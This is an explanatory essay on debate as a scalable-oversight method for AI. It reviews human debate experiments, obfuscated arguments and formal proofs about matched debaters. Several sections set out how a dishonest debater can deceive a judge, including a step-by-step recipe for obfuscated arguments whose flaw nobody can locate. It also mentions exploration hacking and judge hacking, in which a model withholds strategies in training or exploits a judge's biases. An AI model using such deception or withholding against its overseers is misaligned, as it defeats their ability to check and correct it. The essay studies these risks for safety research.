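# Equal capability between debaters as a defense against superhuman deception

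## The equal-capability reply and what it assumes

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which is right. One side's gain is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers now treat it as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

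The method responds to a weakness in ordinary training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. People can rate a robot's backflip even if they couldn't do one, but they cannot reliably rate a long proof or an intricate plan whose flaw is too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might a criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues turned this chain of criticism into a contest that continues until the judge has enough information to decide.

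### The debate game

The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

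The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn through self-play, in which developers have copies of a model play against each other and adjust the model towards the moves that win. Other researchers had trained Go and chess programs in a similar way. Once training is over, developers can stop after the second step and use the answer.

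OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, uses a simple game to show how debate is supposed to expose a lie. Two human debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a human judge cannot. Each debater may reveal a single pixel to the judge during the game, and neither can fake it. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog. Alice marks a thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he lies again and says that the dog is playing in grass and the green thing is a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about one particular pixel and Bob has no plausible story left. Alice then wins by revealing that pixel to the judge.

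The pixel can affect the debate even if Bob never reveals it. If Alice misstates the colour of a spot, Bob can reveal that pixel to prove it, so if he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right. The judge sees almost none of the photograph. Out of a vast number of possible disputes, the debaters pursue one, down to a point small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues argue that if strong debaters chose this dispute, its result is evidence about all the disputes that nobody explored, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better from one game between them.

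Here, Alice is the honest debater, who argues for the true answer, and Bob is the dishonest debater, who argues for a false one. The full game doesn't assign these roles. Both debaters may give the same true answer, and neither has to fool the judge. Experimenters usually assign the sides in advance because they want to know whether honesty wins when someone lies. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that defending a false answer is lying only if the debater believes the answer is false. A debater that believes its assigned false answer is mistaken, so its opponent cannot catch it in a lie.

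The hidden photograph is also a substitute, in this case for superior ability. Irving and colleagues wanted to study debaters more capable than the judge, but in 2018 most AI systems were less capable than people, so they proposed giving the debaters material that the judge could not see. This approach, which researchers call information asymmetry, replaces a debater that thinks better than the judge with one that knows more.

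### The worry and the reply

Debate rewards a system for convincing people. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the concern in a section heading, "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" A system far more capable than its judge could choose misleading evidence or build an argument too subtle for the judge to fault. Irving and colleagues also consider the cruder danger that a system could talk a person into doing something harmful through text alone.

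The worry is most serious when one AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Experimenters call this setup consultancy and compare debate against it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed their version as a worst case of training from human feedback, with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge can question the consultant but has no other expert to turn to.

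In debate, a liar also faces an opponent who is just as capable, knows what the liar knows, and gains from exposing the lie. Michael and colleagues describe the game as one between "two equally-capable expert debaters", neither of whom can get away with a claim that the other can refute to the judge's satisfaction. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same description. The reply extends to manipulation, since if one debater starts manipulating the judge, the other can win by saying so. Irving and colleagues suggest keeping each statement short so that manipulation needs many turns, which gives the opponent time to object.

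Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and if they always endorsed outputs correctly. An equally able opponent is a way to get that knowledge, but it doesn't improve the overseers' judgment about what they hear.

Equal capability alone would not make the judge reliable. Two chess players of equal strength each win about half their decisive games. If debate worked the same way, the judge would side with the liar about half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The reply therefore also needs the game to favour the truth. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical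 question.

The cat-and-dog game makes the claim plausible. Bob has to fit each new lie to everything else in the photograph, whereas Alice can describe what is there. The rules also help Alice. In competitive debating, a speaker loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered, but here exposing one flaw should decide the game, however many other arguments Bob has made. OpenAI's staff found it so hard to construct a detailed lie that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. But this is hard partly because of the limits of human minds. A superhuman system might keep up a large and consistent lie with little effort, and then the claim would have to rest on the structure of the game.

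Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim holds, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only its own. They support this hope with a proof about optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, which they offer as an analogy for real systems.

### What "matched" meant in 2018

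Irving and colleagues write that debate "relies on agents being approximately matched in strength", because a debater that is too strong may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They regard this condition as easy to meet, since developers can give both debaters the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour.

The paper's concern about asymmetry was the order of play, because speaking first might greatly help or hurt a debater. Developers could measure the effect, and the paper suggests several ways to correct for it. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or the judge could compare two debates on the same question with the order reversed. If judges can give graded scores, the disadvantaged side could also receive a fixed bonus, as the second player does in Go.

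The reply needs capability parity, meaning that the honest debater must be as able as the dishonest one at the tasks the debate demands. Identical weights may not ensure this, because the two sides may have different jobs. In some formats, a proposer gives an answer and a critic examines or attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used one set of weights for both roles, with a different prompt for each. Even with shared weights, a model can be a good proposer and a poor critic.

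### Five premises

The equal-capability reply sounds like a single thought, but it holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The honest debater is as able as the dishonest one.
2. A debater of equal ability can detect the lie.
3. Having detected the lie, it can show the flaw within the debate's limits on length and evidence.
4. The judge, having seen the flaw, rules against the liar.
5. Training produces debaters that actually do these things.

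As a rough model, let *d* be the chance that the honest debater detects a lie, *s* the chance that it then shows the flaw, and *j* the chance that the judge then rules correctly. If we pessimistically assume that the judge believes the liar whenever any of these steps fails, the lie succeeds with probability 1 − *dsj*. A debater that tells the truth against an honest opponent can expect to win about half the time, so lying is the worse strategy only if *dsj* is above one half. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the honest debater wins 73 per cent of debates, and lying is the worse strategy. If each step succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the honest debater wins 42 per cent, and training would reward lying.

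Real judges reject some lies without help, so the threshold would be less demanding in practice. But the calculation shows that a refuter can be fairly good at every step and still lose the game. It also shows why the premise about training is separate from the rest. Training rewards winning, so a debater will learn honesty from the game only if honesty wins in the debates it actually plays.

### Four skills under one word

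"Capability" in this argument covers at least four skills: inventing a lie, detecting one, explaining the flaw and persuading the judge. Carro and colleagues also treat capability as broad when they compare debaters with judges. They prefer to measure the gap by general benchmark scores because, they argue, these cover more of what capability means, including persuasion, than a single advantage such as access to a hidden text.

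Irving and colleagues distinguish detecting a lie from explaining it. They consider a variant of the debate game in which each debater can read the other's activations, the internal signals that a model computes as it works. They write that this access would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater may know from the activations that its opponent is lying, but it still has to give a reason to the judge, who cannot read them.

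A refutation may be correct and clear to an expert but fail to persuade the judge, while a fluent falsehood succeeds. Michael and colleagues account for this in their description of the game, which requires a refutation to be convincing "in the eyes of the judge".

Because the two debaters share weights, each is as good as the other at inventing lies and at detecting them. But when one copy lies, its skill at inventing lies is pitted against the other's skill at detecting the lie and explaining what is wrong with it, and sharing weights doesn't make those two skills equal. A model could be excellent at composing false proofs and mediocre at finding errors in them, and two copies of it would still be equally capable. The central claim therefore has to be that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

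### Where the objections apply

Critics who doubt that catching a lie is as easy as telling one are questioning the premises about detecting the lie and showing the flaw. The clearest case is the obfuscated argument, a false argument of many plausible steps whose flaw neither debater can locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why a debater using such an argument wins under the usual rules. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a flaw, but finding it would take more computation than either can perform, and a debater that cannot identify a flaw in its opponent's argument loses. Equal capability does not prevent this, because the liar can make the argument without knowing where the flaw is.

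A refutation can fail because the argument is too long, even when the honest debater knows exactly where the error lies. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater names a lemma as the first mistake, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can check by its logical form. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical without the other pointing out the flaw.

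Training may not keep the debaters matched, which is an objection both to the premise that they are equally able and to the premise that training produces good debaters. Two copies of one model start with equal ability, but training can improve one role faster than the other. It can also make both debaters honest and then let them forget how to catch a liar, a cycle that Irving and colleagues themselves describe. Buhl and colleagues add the possibility of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. For example, the honest debater might be able to make a good counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning about it.

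The remaining objection is that the judge may rule wrongly even after the honest debater has exposed the lie. Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, whereas debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. If an honest refutation depends on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not, the debaters' equal knowledge doesn't help the honest one. The remedies they suggest all concern the judging: taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and providing clearer instructions and practice. They leave it to experiment whether people can judge well enough for honest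 play to win.

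## Debates between equally expert people

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, few AI systems could argue well enough to test it, so researchers began with people. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* proposes experiments in which two people replace the AI debaters and argue before a human judge. Machine learning researchers would then apply the lessons. If the debaters know the subject equally well, and better than the judge does, the experiment reproduces the situation in the equal-capability reply at a human level of skill.

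Researchers at New York University had equally expert people debate short stories. Their first two experiments showed no benefit from debate, but a later one showed a moderate benefit. A team at OpenAI ran similar debates about physics and encountered obfuscated arguments, which contained flaws that an equally expert opponent could not find.

### Debates about stories

The New York experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A person can usually answer a question after reading the story, but otherwise must guess or rely on someone who has read it.

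For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 professional writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The researchers expected false answers to be harder to defend, so they paid a writer 50 cents for each judge who chose a wrong answer the writer had argued for, and 10 cents for each judge who chose a right one. The published collection contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for the correct answer, which makes 1,472 one-turn debates.

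The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, the two arguments and the quotations. The same workers also judged other questions with the story alone, or with the story and quotations but no arguments. They were most accurate with quotations and no arguments. Accuracy was 63 to 70 per cent with the story alone, 72 to 74 per cent with quotations, and 68 to 72 per cent with quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

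A one-turn debate is a poor test of rebuttal because the honest debater never gets to answer the lie. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had writers read the earlier arguments and add counter-arguments. This time they tested 32 judges and kept the best 16, who had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

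The counter-arguments didn't help either. When abstaining paid little, judges chose the correct answer 74.8 per cent of the time without any arguments and 72.2 per cent of the time after reading both rounds. Wrong answers rose from 17.5 to 20.7 per cent. When abstaining paid more, judges were correct 66.7 per cent of the time without arguments and 64.7 per cent with them, and the rate of wrong answers hardly changed. None of these differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

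Poor writing doesn't explain the result, because when Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, the averages were all above 7. Counter-arguments for the correct answer scored 7.9 and those for the wrong answer 7.1, so the honest side argued slightly better, but the judges still gained nothing from it. The type of question may have mattered more. When one answer was plainly false, the honest writer could expose it by pointing to facts in the text, which put the dishonest writer at a strong disadvantage. When the question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the two sides were about equally convincing.

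### Longer debates and a better-isolated judge

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories with different rules. Their judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters chose to quote. The judge could question both sides and decided when the debate ended. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Judges stated a probability for each answer after every round. They lost a small part of their score for each extra round, which discouraged them from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

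Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates on the university's debate team and six members of the research team. Judges chose the correct answer 84 per cent of the time in 154 debates, and 74 per cent of the time in 96 consultancies, where no opponent answered the expert. Because some of the questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who knew the story would have scored only about 92.5 per cent.

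The judges saw too little of the story to reach this result by reading it in pieces. An average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5 per cent of the text, while an average consultancy lasted four rounds and revealed 5.8 per cent. Even with more of the text revealed, dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. A debater's claim gains some credibility when the other side leaves it unchallenged, even without a supporting quotation, but a consultant's claims can't gain credibility this way because there is no opponent to challenge them.

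The difference of ten percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also didn't randomly assign questions and people to the two conditions. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy in June, by which time some participants had changed. When they adjusted for the skill of individual judges, the p-value was 0.049.

Michael and colleagues suggest that debate worked here, but not in the two earlier experiments, because the debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and the gap in knowledge was wider. Judges in the earlier experiments could search the story themselves and scored about 75 per cent without arguments, so the debaters had little to add. Judges in the later experiment could not see the story and began almost every debate close to 50–50. The experiments also made different comparisons. The earlier ones tested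 whether arguments help a judge who can investigate alone, while the later one tested whether an opponent helps a judge who has to depend on experts. The equal-capability reply is about judges who depend on experts, so the positive result is more relevant to it, even though that result is statistically fragile.

### Why the judges still got some debates wrong

The judges decided about 25 of the 154 debates wrongly. Michael and colleagues read each of these and labelled what had gone wrong, often with more than one label per debate. The most informative labels are these:

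| Source of the error | What happened | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| Judge | Followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater encouraged | 29% |
| Judge | Ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| Judge | Misread the question | 17% |
| Honest debater | Did not present important evidence when it was needed | 46% |
| Honest debater | Did not respond to the opponent | 21% |
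| Honest debater | Said something false, which the opponent exposed | 8% |
| Question | Had a false premise or a plainly wrong official answer | 13% |

There were so few debates that each percentage represents only a small number of cases (46 per cent is about 11 debates). Still, the failures occurred at more than one of the steps the reply depends on. In the most common case, the honest debater had the whole story, including the decisive evidence, but didn't use that evidence, so equal knowledge did not ensure a good refutation. In the second most common, the honest debater made the refutation but the judge overlooked it.

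Michael and colleagues find the honest debaters' mistakes encouraging because better debaters should make fewer of them. Accuracy was also higher with their human debaters than with GPT-4, a weaker debater. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues say only further experiments can show which side would gain more.

Their most important caveat is that, in the debates the honest side won, the students arguing for false answers may have missed a winning strategy or given up too soon. In that case the 84 per cent partly reflects poor lying. Researchers can't rule this out by reading the transcripts. They can see when an honest debater overlooked a useful quotation, because the quotation is in the story. But to see that a dishonest debater overlooked a winning lie, they would have to invent the lie themselves and then guess whether the judge would have believed it and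 whether the opponent could have answered it. Michael and colleagues conclude that debaters need much stronger pressure to find such strategies, and this pressure may become practical only with AI debaters.

### The search for a winning lie

The OpenAI team had already looked for such strategies. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work from the second half of 2019 in which they tried to break debate, repaired the rules and tried again. Team members and hired contractors did the debating.

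The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little calculation. For example, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? The team wanted questions that debaters understood thoroughly and that intelligent judges often got wrong. In later work, they gave potential judges a short test and accepted those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

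The team first planned to collect many verdicts and compare accuracy with a baseline, as the New York researchers later did. They then adopted a stricter target instead. Judges should reach the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate, and debaters should feel that dishonesty is a losing strategy. The results therefore describe how debates failed and include no accuracy figures to compare with the 84 per cent.

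The first debates were free-form text exchanges, and they failed even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to regain control of the conversation. To refute an argument, the honest debater had to keep the discussion on its weak part, and often could not.

So the team imposed a structure in which each debater supported an answer with a few short claims and the opponent objected to some of them. The debaters then chose one disputed claim and held the next round about that claim alone. This narrowing, which researchers call *recursion*, continued until the dispute was small enough for the judge to decide. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

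Recursion made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest debater. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. If it means the ice alone, the displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch.

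The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which claim the later rounds focus on, so it cannot pick the meaning that would help the opponent there. If it gives a definite answer, the honest debater attacks whichever claim that answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters imitated the rule by going back to an earlier point when an answer surprised the other side, or by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate.

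Equal capability helps the honest debater. The theoretical argument for cross-examination assumes that the two debaters are copies and know everything about each other, so the honest one can predict how the dishonest one will answer and choose its attack accordingly.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, list the problems they met and the rules they added. The main ones were these:

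| What the dishonest debater could do | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Evade questions and change the subject | Recursion on one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | A separate question in each round about which answer the claims support |
| Change the meaning of a phrase | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
| Return to the same question endlessly | A small charge for choosing where to recurse |
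| Claim 99.99 per cent certainty where 98 per cent is right | Scoring by the accuracy of stated probabilities instead of by wins |

To explain the last row, suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. A debater who puts the chance at 99.99 per cent will look better than one who says 98 per cent 98 times out of 100, so a rule that counts only wins rewards the exaggeration.

These rules dealt with lies whose flaw the honest debater could identify. They didn't deal with obfuscated arguments.

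### How an expert built an argument she could not fault

In an early debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which states that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which would make water squirt further from it.

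Barnes argued both sides of the debate herself, so the two debaters were equally capable. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was at fault.

She had a good argument of her own, about perpetual motion, but the judge couldn't simply prefer it, because recursion is meant to spare the judge from weighing one large argument against another in a field the judge doesn't understand. Under those rules, an argument stands until someone shows a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater could use confusing arguments of this kind to force a draw. That would undermine the incentive to be honest, because an honest debater facing an honest opponent does no better than a draw.

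By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They gave a general method:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the claim has enough substance that, if it is false and you may assume it anyway, it helps your case.
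4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer, then do the same for each of these new claims.

After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated many substantial false assumptions, from which a false conclusion follows easily. The debater never needs to know which claims are false.

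Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that shows exactly how the error gets lost. Let *F* be a false statement that the liar must defend. The liar picks some statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*, so at least one of them must be false. If *A* is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If *A* is true, only the second is false. Either way, exactly one assertion is false, and anyone unsure about *A* is equally unsure which one it is.

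The liar can now support each assertion in the same way. To defend *A*, the liar chooses another 50–50 statement *B*, and asserts that *B* implies *A* and that "*B* implies *A*" itself implies *A*. If *A* is true, both assertions are true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. The liar splits the second original assertion in two using a third statement, *C*. Only one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Another round gives eight assertions, and another gives sixteen.

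### Why parity doesn't help

Suppose an argument has 100 plausible steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. If the rules let the honest debater challenge only one step, they will pick the false one 1 time in 100. If the judge accepts the argument whenever the challenged step holds up, the dishonest debater will win the other 99 times.

In the earlier model, the honest debater's chance of detecting the lie, *d*, is 1, because both debaters know that the conclusion is false. If the judge is also perfect, *j* is 1. The chance of showing the flaw, *s*, is 0.01, so *dsj* is 0.01, far below the one half required for honesty. The honest debater would need 50 challenges to reach one half.

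Seven rounds of splitting would produce 128 final assertions, but the debaters explore only the branch in dispute, so the liar states just two assertions per round, or 14 in total. The honest debater has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching the false assertion, because that requires choosing the correct half seven times in a row. Each further round requires two more assertions from the liar and halves the honest debater's chance.

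Sharing the liar's knowledge doesn't help the honest debater, because the liar doesn't know where the flaw is either. Reading the liar's activations, as in the variant of the game that Irving and colleagues considered, would show that the liar disbelieves the conclusion but not which step is wrong. Making both debaters more capable may not help. They could then find flaws in longer arguments, but the liar could also write longer ones, and in the logical example adding steps takes much less work than searching them.

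Flaws are much easier to find when there are many of them. If 10 of the 100 steps were false, an honest debater with ten challenges would find at least one flaw about 67 per cent of the time, even choosing at random. If only one step were false, it would find the flaw 10 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore think that debate can still establish a conclusion if the argument for it is either short enough to search or so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are false. They doubt that arguments of either sort can justify many important decisions.

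The difficulty arises because experts rely on concepts and intuitions built up over years of similar problems, which can justify 90 per cent confidence in an answer. To convince a layperson, they have to replace these with a long chain of elementary steps that has little in common with their original reasoning. Experts can still recognise a wrong answer by intuition, but that intuition may be useless for finding the faulty step in an unfamiliar argument.

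### Can the honest debater describe the trick?

The honest debater could tell the judge that the opponent's argument is obfuscated, meaning that it depends on every step being right and is long enough to hide an error. A reader suggested something similar in the discussion of the post, a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The person who replied agreed that this was the obvious next step, but warned that an expert's grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend before a layperson. A physicist who has worked through many problems might feel, perhaps reliably, that one approach makes things messy and another keeps them clean, without having an argument for this that a judge can check.

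A more serious difficulty is that the dishonest debater can make the same accusation against a sound argument. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for their physics problems also became long, and an error at almost any point could overturn them. Two of the unfinished ones had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed very little, with one putting the probability of a claim at nearly 100 per cent and the other at 96 per cent at most. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of such a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

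In both cases, then, the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says that it is very unlikely to contain an error, and the other says that there is an error somewhere but can't locate it. Checking steps at random is a slow way to tell the two cases apart. A judge might start out thinking it equally likely that a 100-step argument is sound or has one false step. If the judge checks ten random steps, all ten will be correct every time for a sound argument and 90 per cent of the time for the flawed one. Finding ten correct steps should therefore make the judge only about 53 per cent confident that the argument is sound. That confidence rises to 67 per cent after 50 correct steps and passes 90 per cent only after 89, and a judge who can check that many steps has little need for debaters.

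Changing the burden of proof only shifts the advantage between the debater who makes a long argument and the one who attacks it. If the judge trusts every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, liars will write long arguments. If the judge distrusts long arguments, a liar can defeat any true answer that needs one by claiming that the argument hides an error.

Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones. An obfuscated argument does not reflect its author's reasons for believing anything, but an honest argument written for a layperson may not reflect the expert's reasons either. Mathematicians have also accepted some false proofs for years, which suggests that even specialists can't reliably recognise a bad argument by its general appearance.

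The honest debater can sometimes do better. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether a very large number has prime factors, where neither debater can find the factors. The honest debater shows that the number isn't prime by using a standard test, and gives a proof that the test works. The liar picks a value *X* and asserts that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater can say which only by finding a factor. The judge might accept that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. If so, the liar's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it contains none, whereas the honest debater's failure to find a factor proves nothing. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. There was no such obvious contrast in the physics arguments.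 Researchers have since designed the prover-estimator debate protocol with this problem in mind.

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's. A respondent agreed that this works if the arguments are short enough to write out. But part of the appeal of debate was that it might settle questions whose full arguments are too long for anyone to write.

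### How far the human evidence goes

The evidence for obfuscated arguments consists of a logical construction and a few worked examples. Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three physics problems. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and one reader asked for that test in the discussion. They were also less sure how useful the technique is in free-form debates, because a liar there can simply evade and confuse.

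Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. Their questions probably made obfuscation harder. In a debate about a story, an honest debater who remembers the relevant scene can often quote it, and the judge knows the quotation is genuine. The physics debates had no text to quote that would settle the answer, and a claim could depend on a long series of further claims. The two findings are compatible if debate works better where short pieces of evidence can decide the question.

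None of these experiments tested debaters far more capable than their judge. The New York debaters knew more than the judge but had no special advantage in reasoning or persuasion. They had months to discover dishonest strategies, while an AI debater could play vastly more games and learn from each result. One reply in the discussion of the physics debates also raised the possibility that AI models could use obfuscation well, while people are not naturally good at it. A low rate of successful lies among students therefore doesn't rule out a much higher rate for a better liar.

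Failures among people don't necessarily carry over to superhuman debaters either, because a superhuman honest debater might find errors that Barnes could not. The logical construction is most likely to carry over, since it only requires some statements whose truth neither debater can determine. Barnes and colleagues also acknowledged that even if they had found rules no human liar could beat, they might still have been uncertain whether those rules would hold for superhuman debaters.

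## What proofs show about matched and unmatched debaters

Because students and physicists cannot stand in for a superhuman liar, theorists model the debaters and the judge as idealised algorithms, fix how much computing power each has, and prove who wins. "Capability" here means only the amount of computation a debater can perform. The equal-capability reply then becomes a question with a definite answer, which is how much computing power the honest debater needs to beat a liar of a given strength. Since 2018, the answer has changed with each new set of debate rules.

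The proofs assume one premise of the reply, that once a dispute has been narrowed to a single small question, the judge answers it correctly or errs only at random. They therefore don't cover judge hacking.

### Two debaters with unlimited power

In the theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018, the debaters can compute anything, but the judge is a *polynomial-time* procedure. This means that the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube.

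The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include determining who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly, and predicting the state of a deterministic physical system after exponentially many steps, provided that a description of the state stays short. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

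The proof builds from simpler cases. A judge alone can solve only easy problems. If Alice may propose a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a large sudoku. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only when she has a statement *x* that the judge would accept after every possible reply *y*. Logicians write this as ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question, *H* is the judge's procedure, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. Computer scientists had long known that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this alternating form with polynomially many turns, so the theorem follows almost immediately.

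Irving and colleagues illustrate it with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half where her figure is wrong, and she has to divide that half in turn. One way the debate could go is this:

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's figures for the two parts | True figures |
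|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 1–50: 15; 51–100: 11 | 15 and 10 |
| 2 | 51–100 | 51–75: 7; 76–100: 4 | 6 and 4 |
| 3 | 51–75 | 51–63: 4; 64–75: 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 4 | 51–63 | 51–57: 2; 58–63: 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 51–57 | 51–54: 2; 55–57: 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 6 | 51–54 | 51–52: 1; 53–54: 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 7 | 51–52 | 51: 1; 52: 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, and Bob wins. The judge has done seven additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a trillion would take about forty rounds. If Alice had started with 25, she could have answered truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no winning move.

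As the numbers get larger, Bob's work grows much faster than the judge's. To know which half contains the error, he has to count the primes in it himself. This is easy for numbers up to 100. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate would last about 200 rounds, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could complete. The theorem covers this case only because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power.

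The theorem assumes equally able debaters, since both are unlimited, but its proof doesn't use that equality. The honest side has a winning reply to every strategy, so the liar's ability makes no difference as long as the honest side can find the reply. Two copies of a real model may be perfectly matched and still both fall far short of this, and a dishonest debater can exploit that shortfall with obfuscated arguments. Irving and colleagues don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

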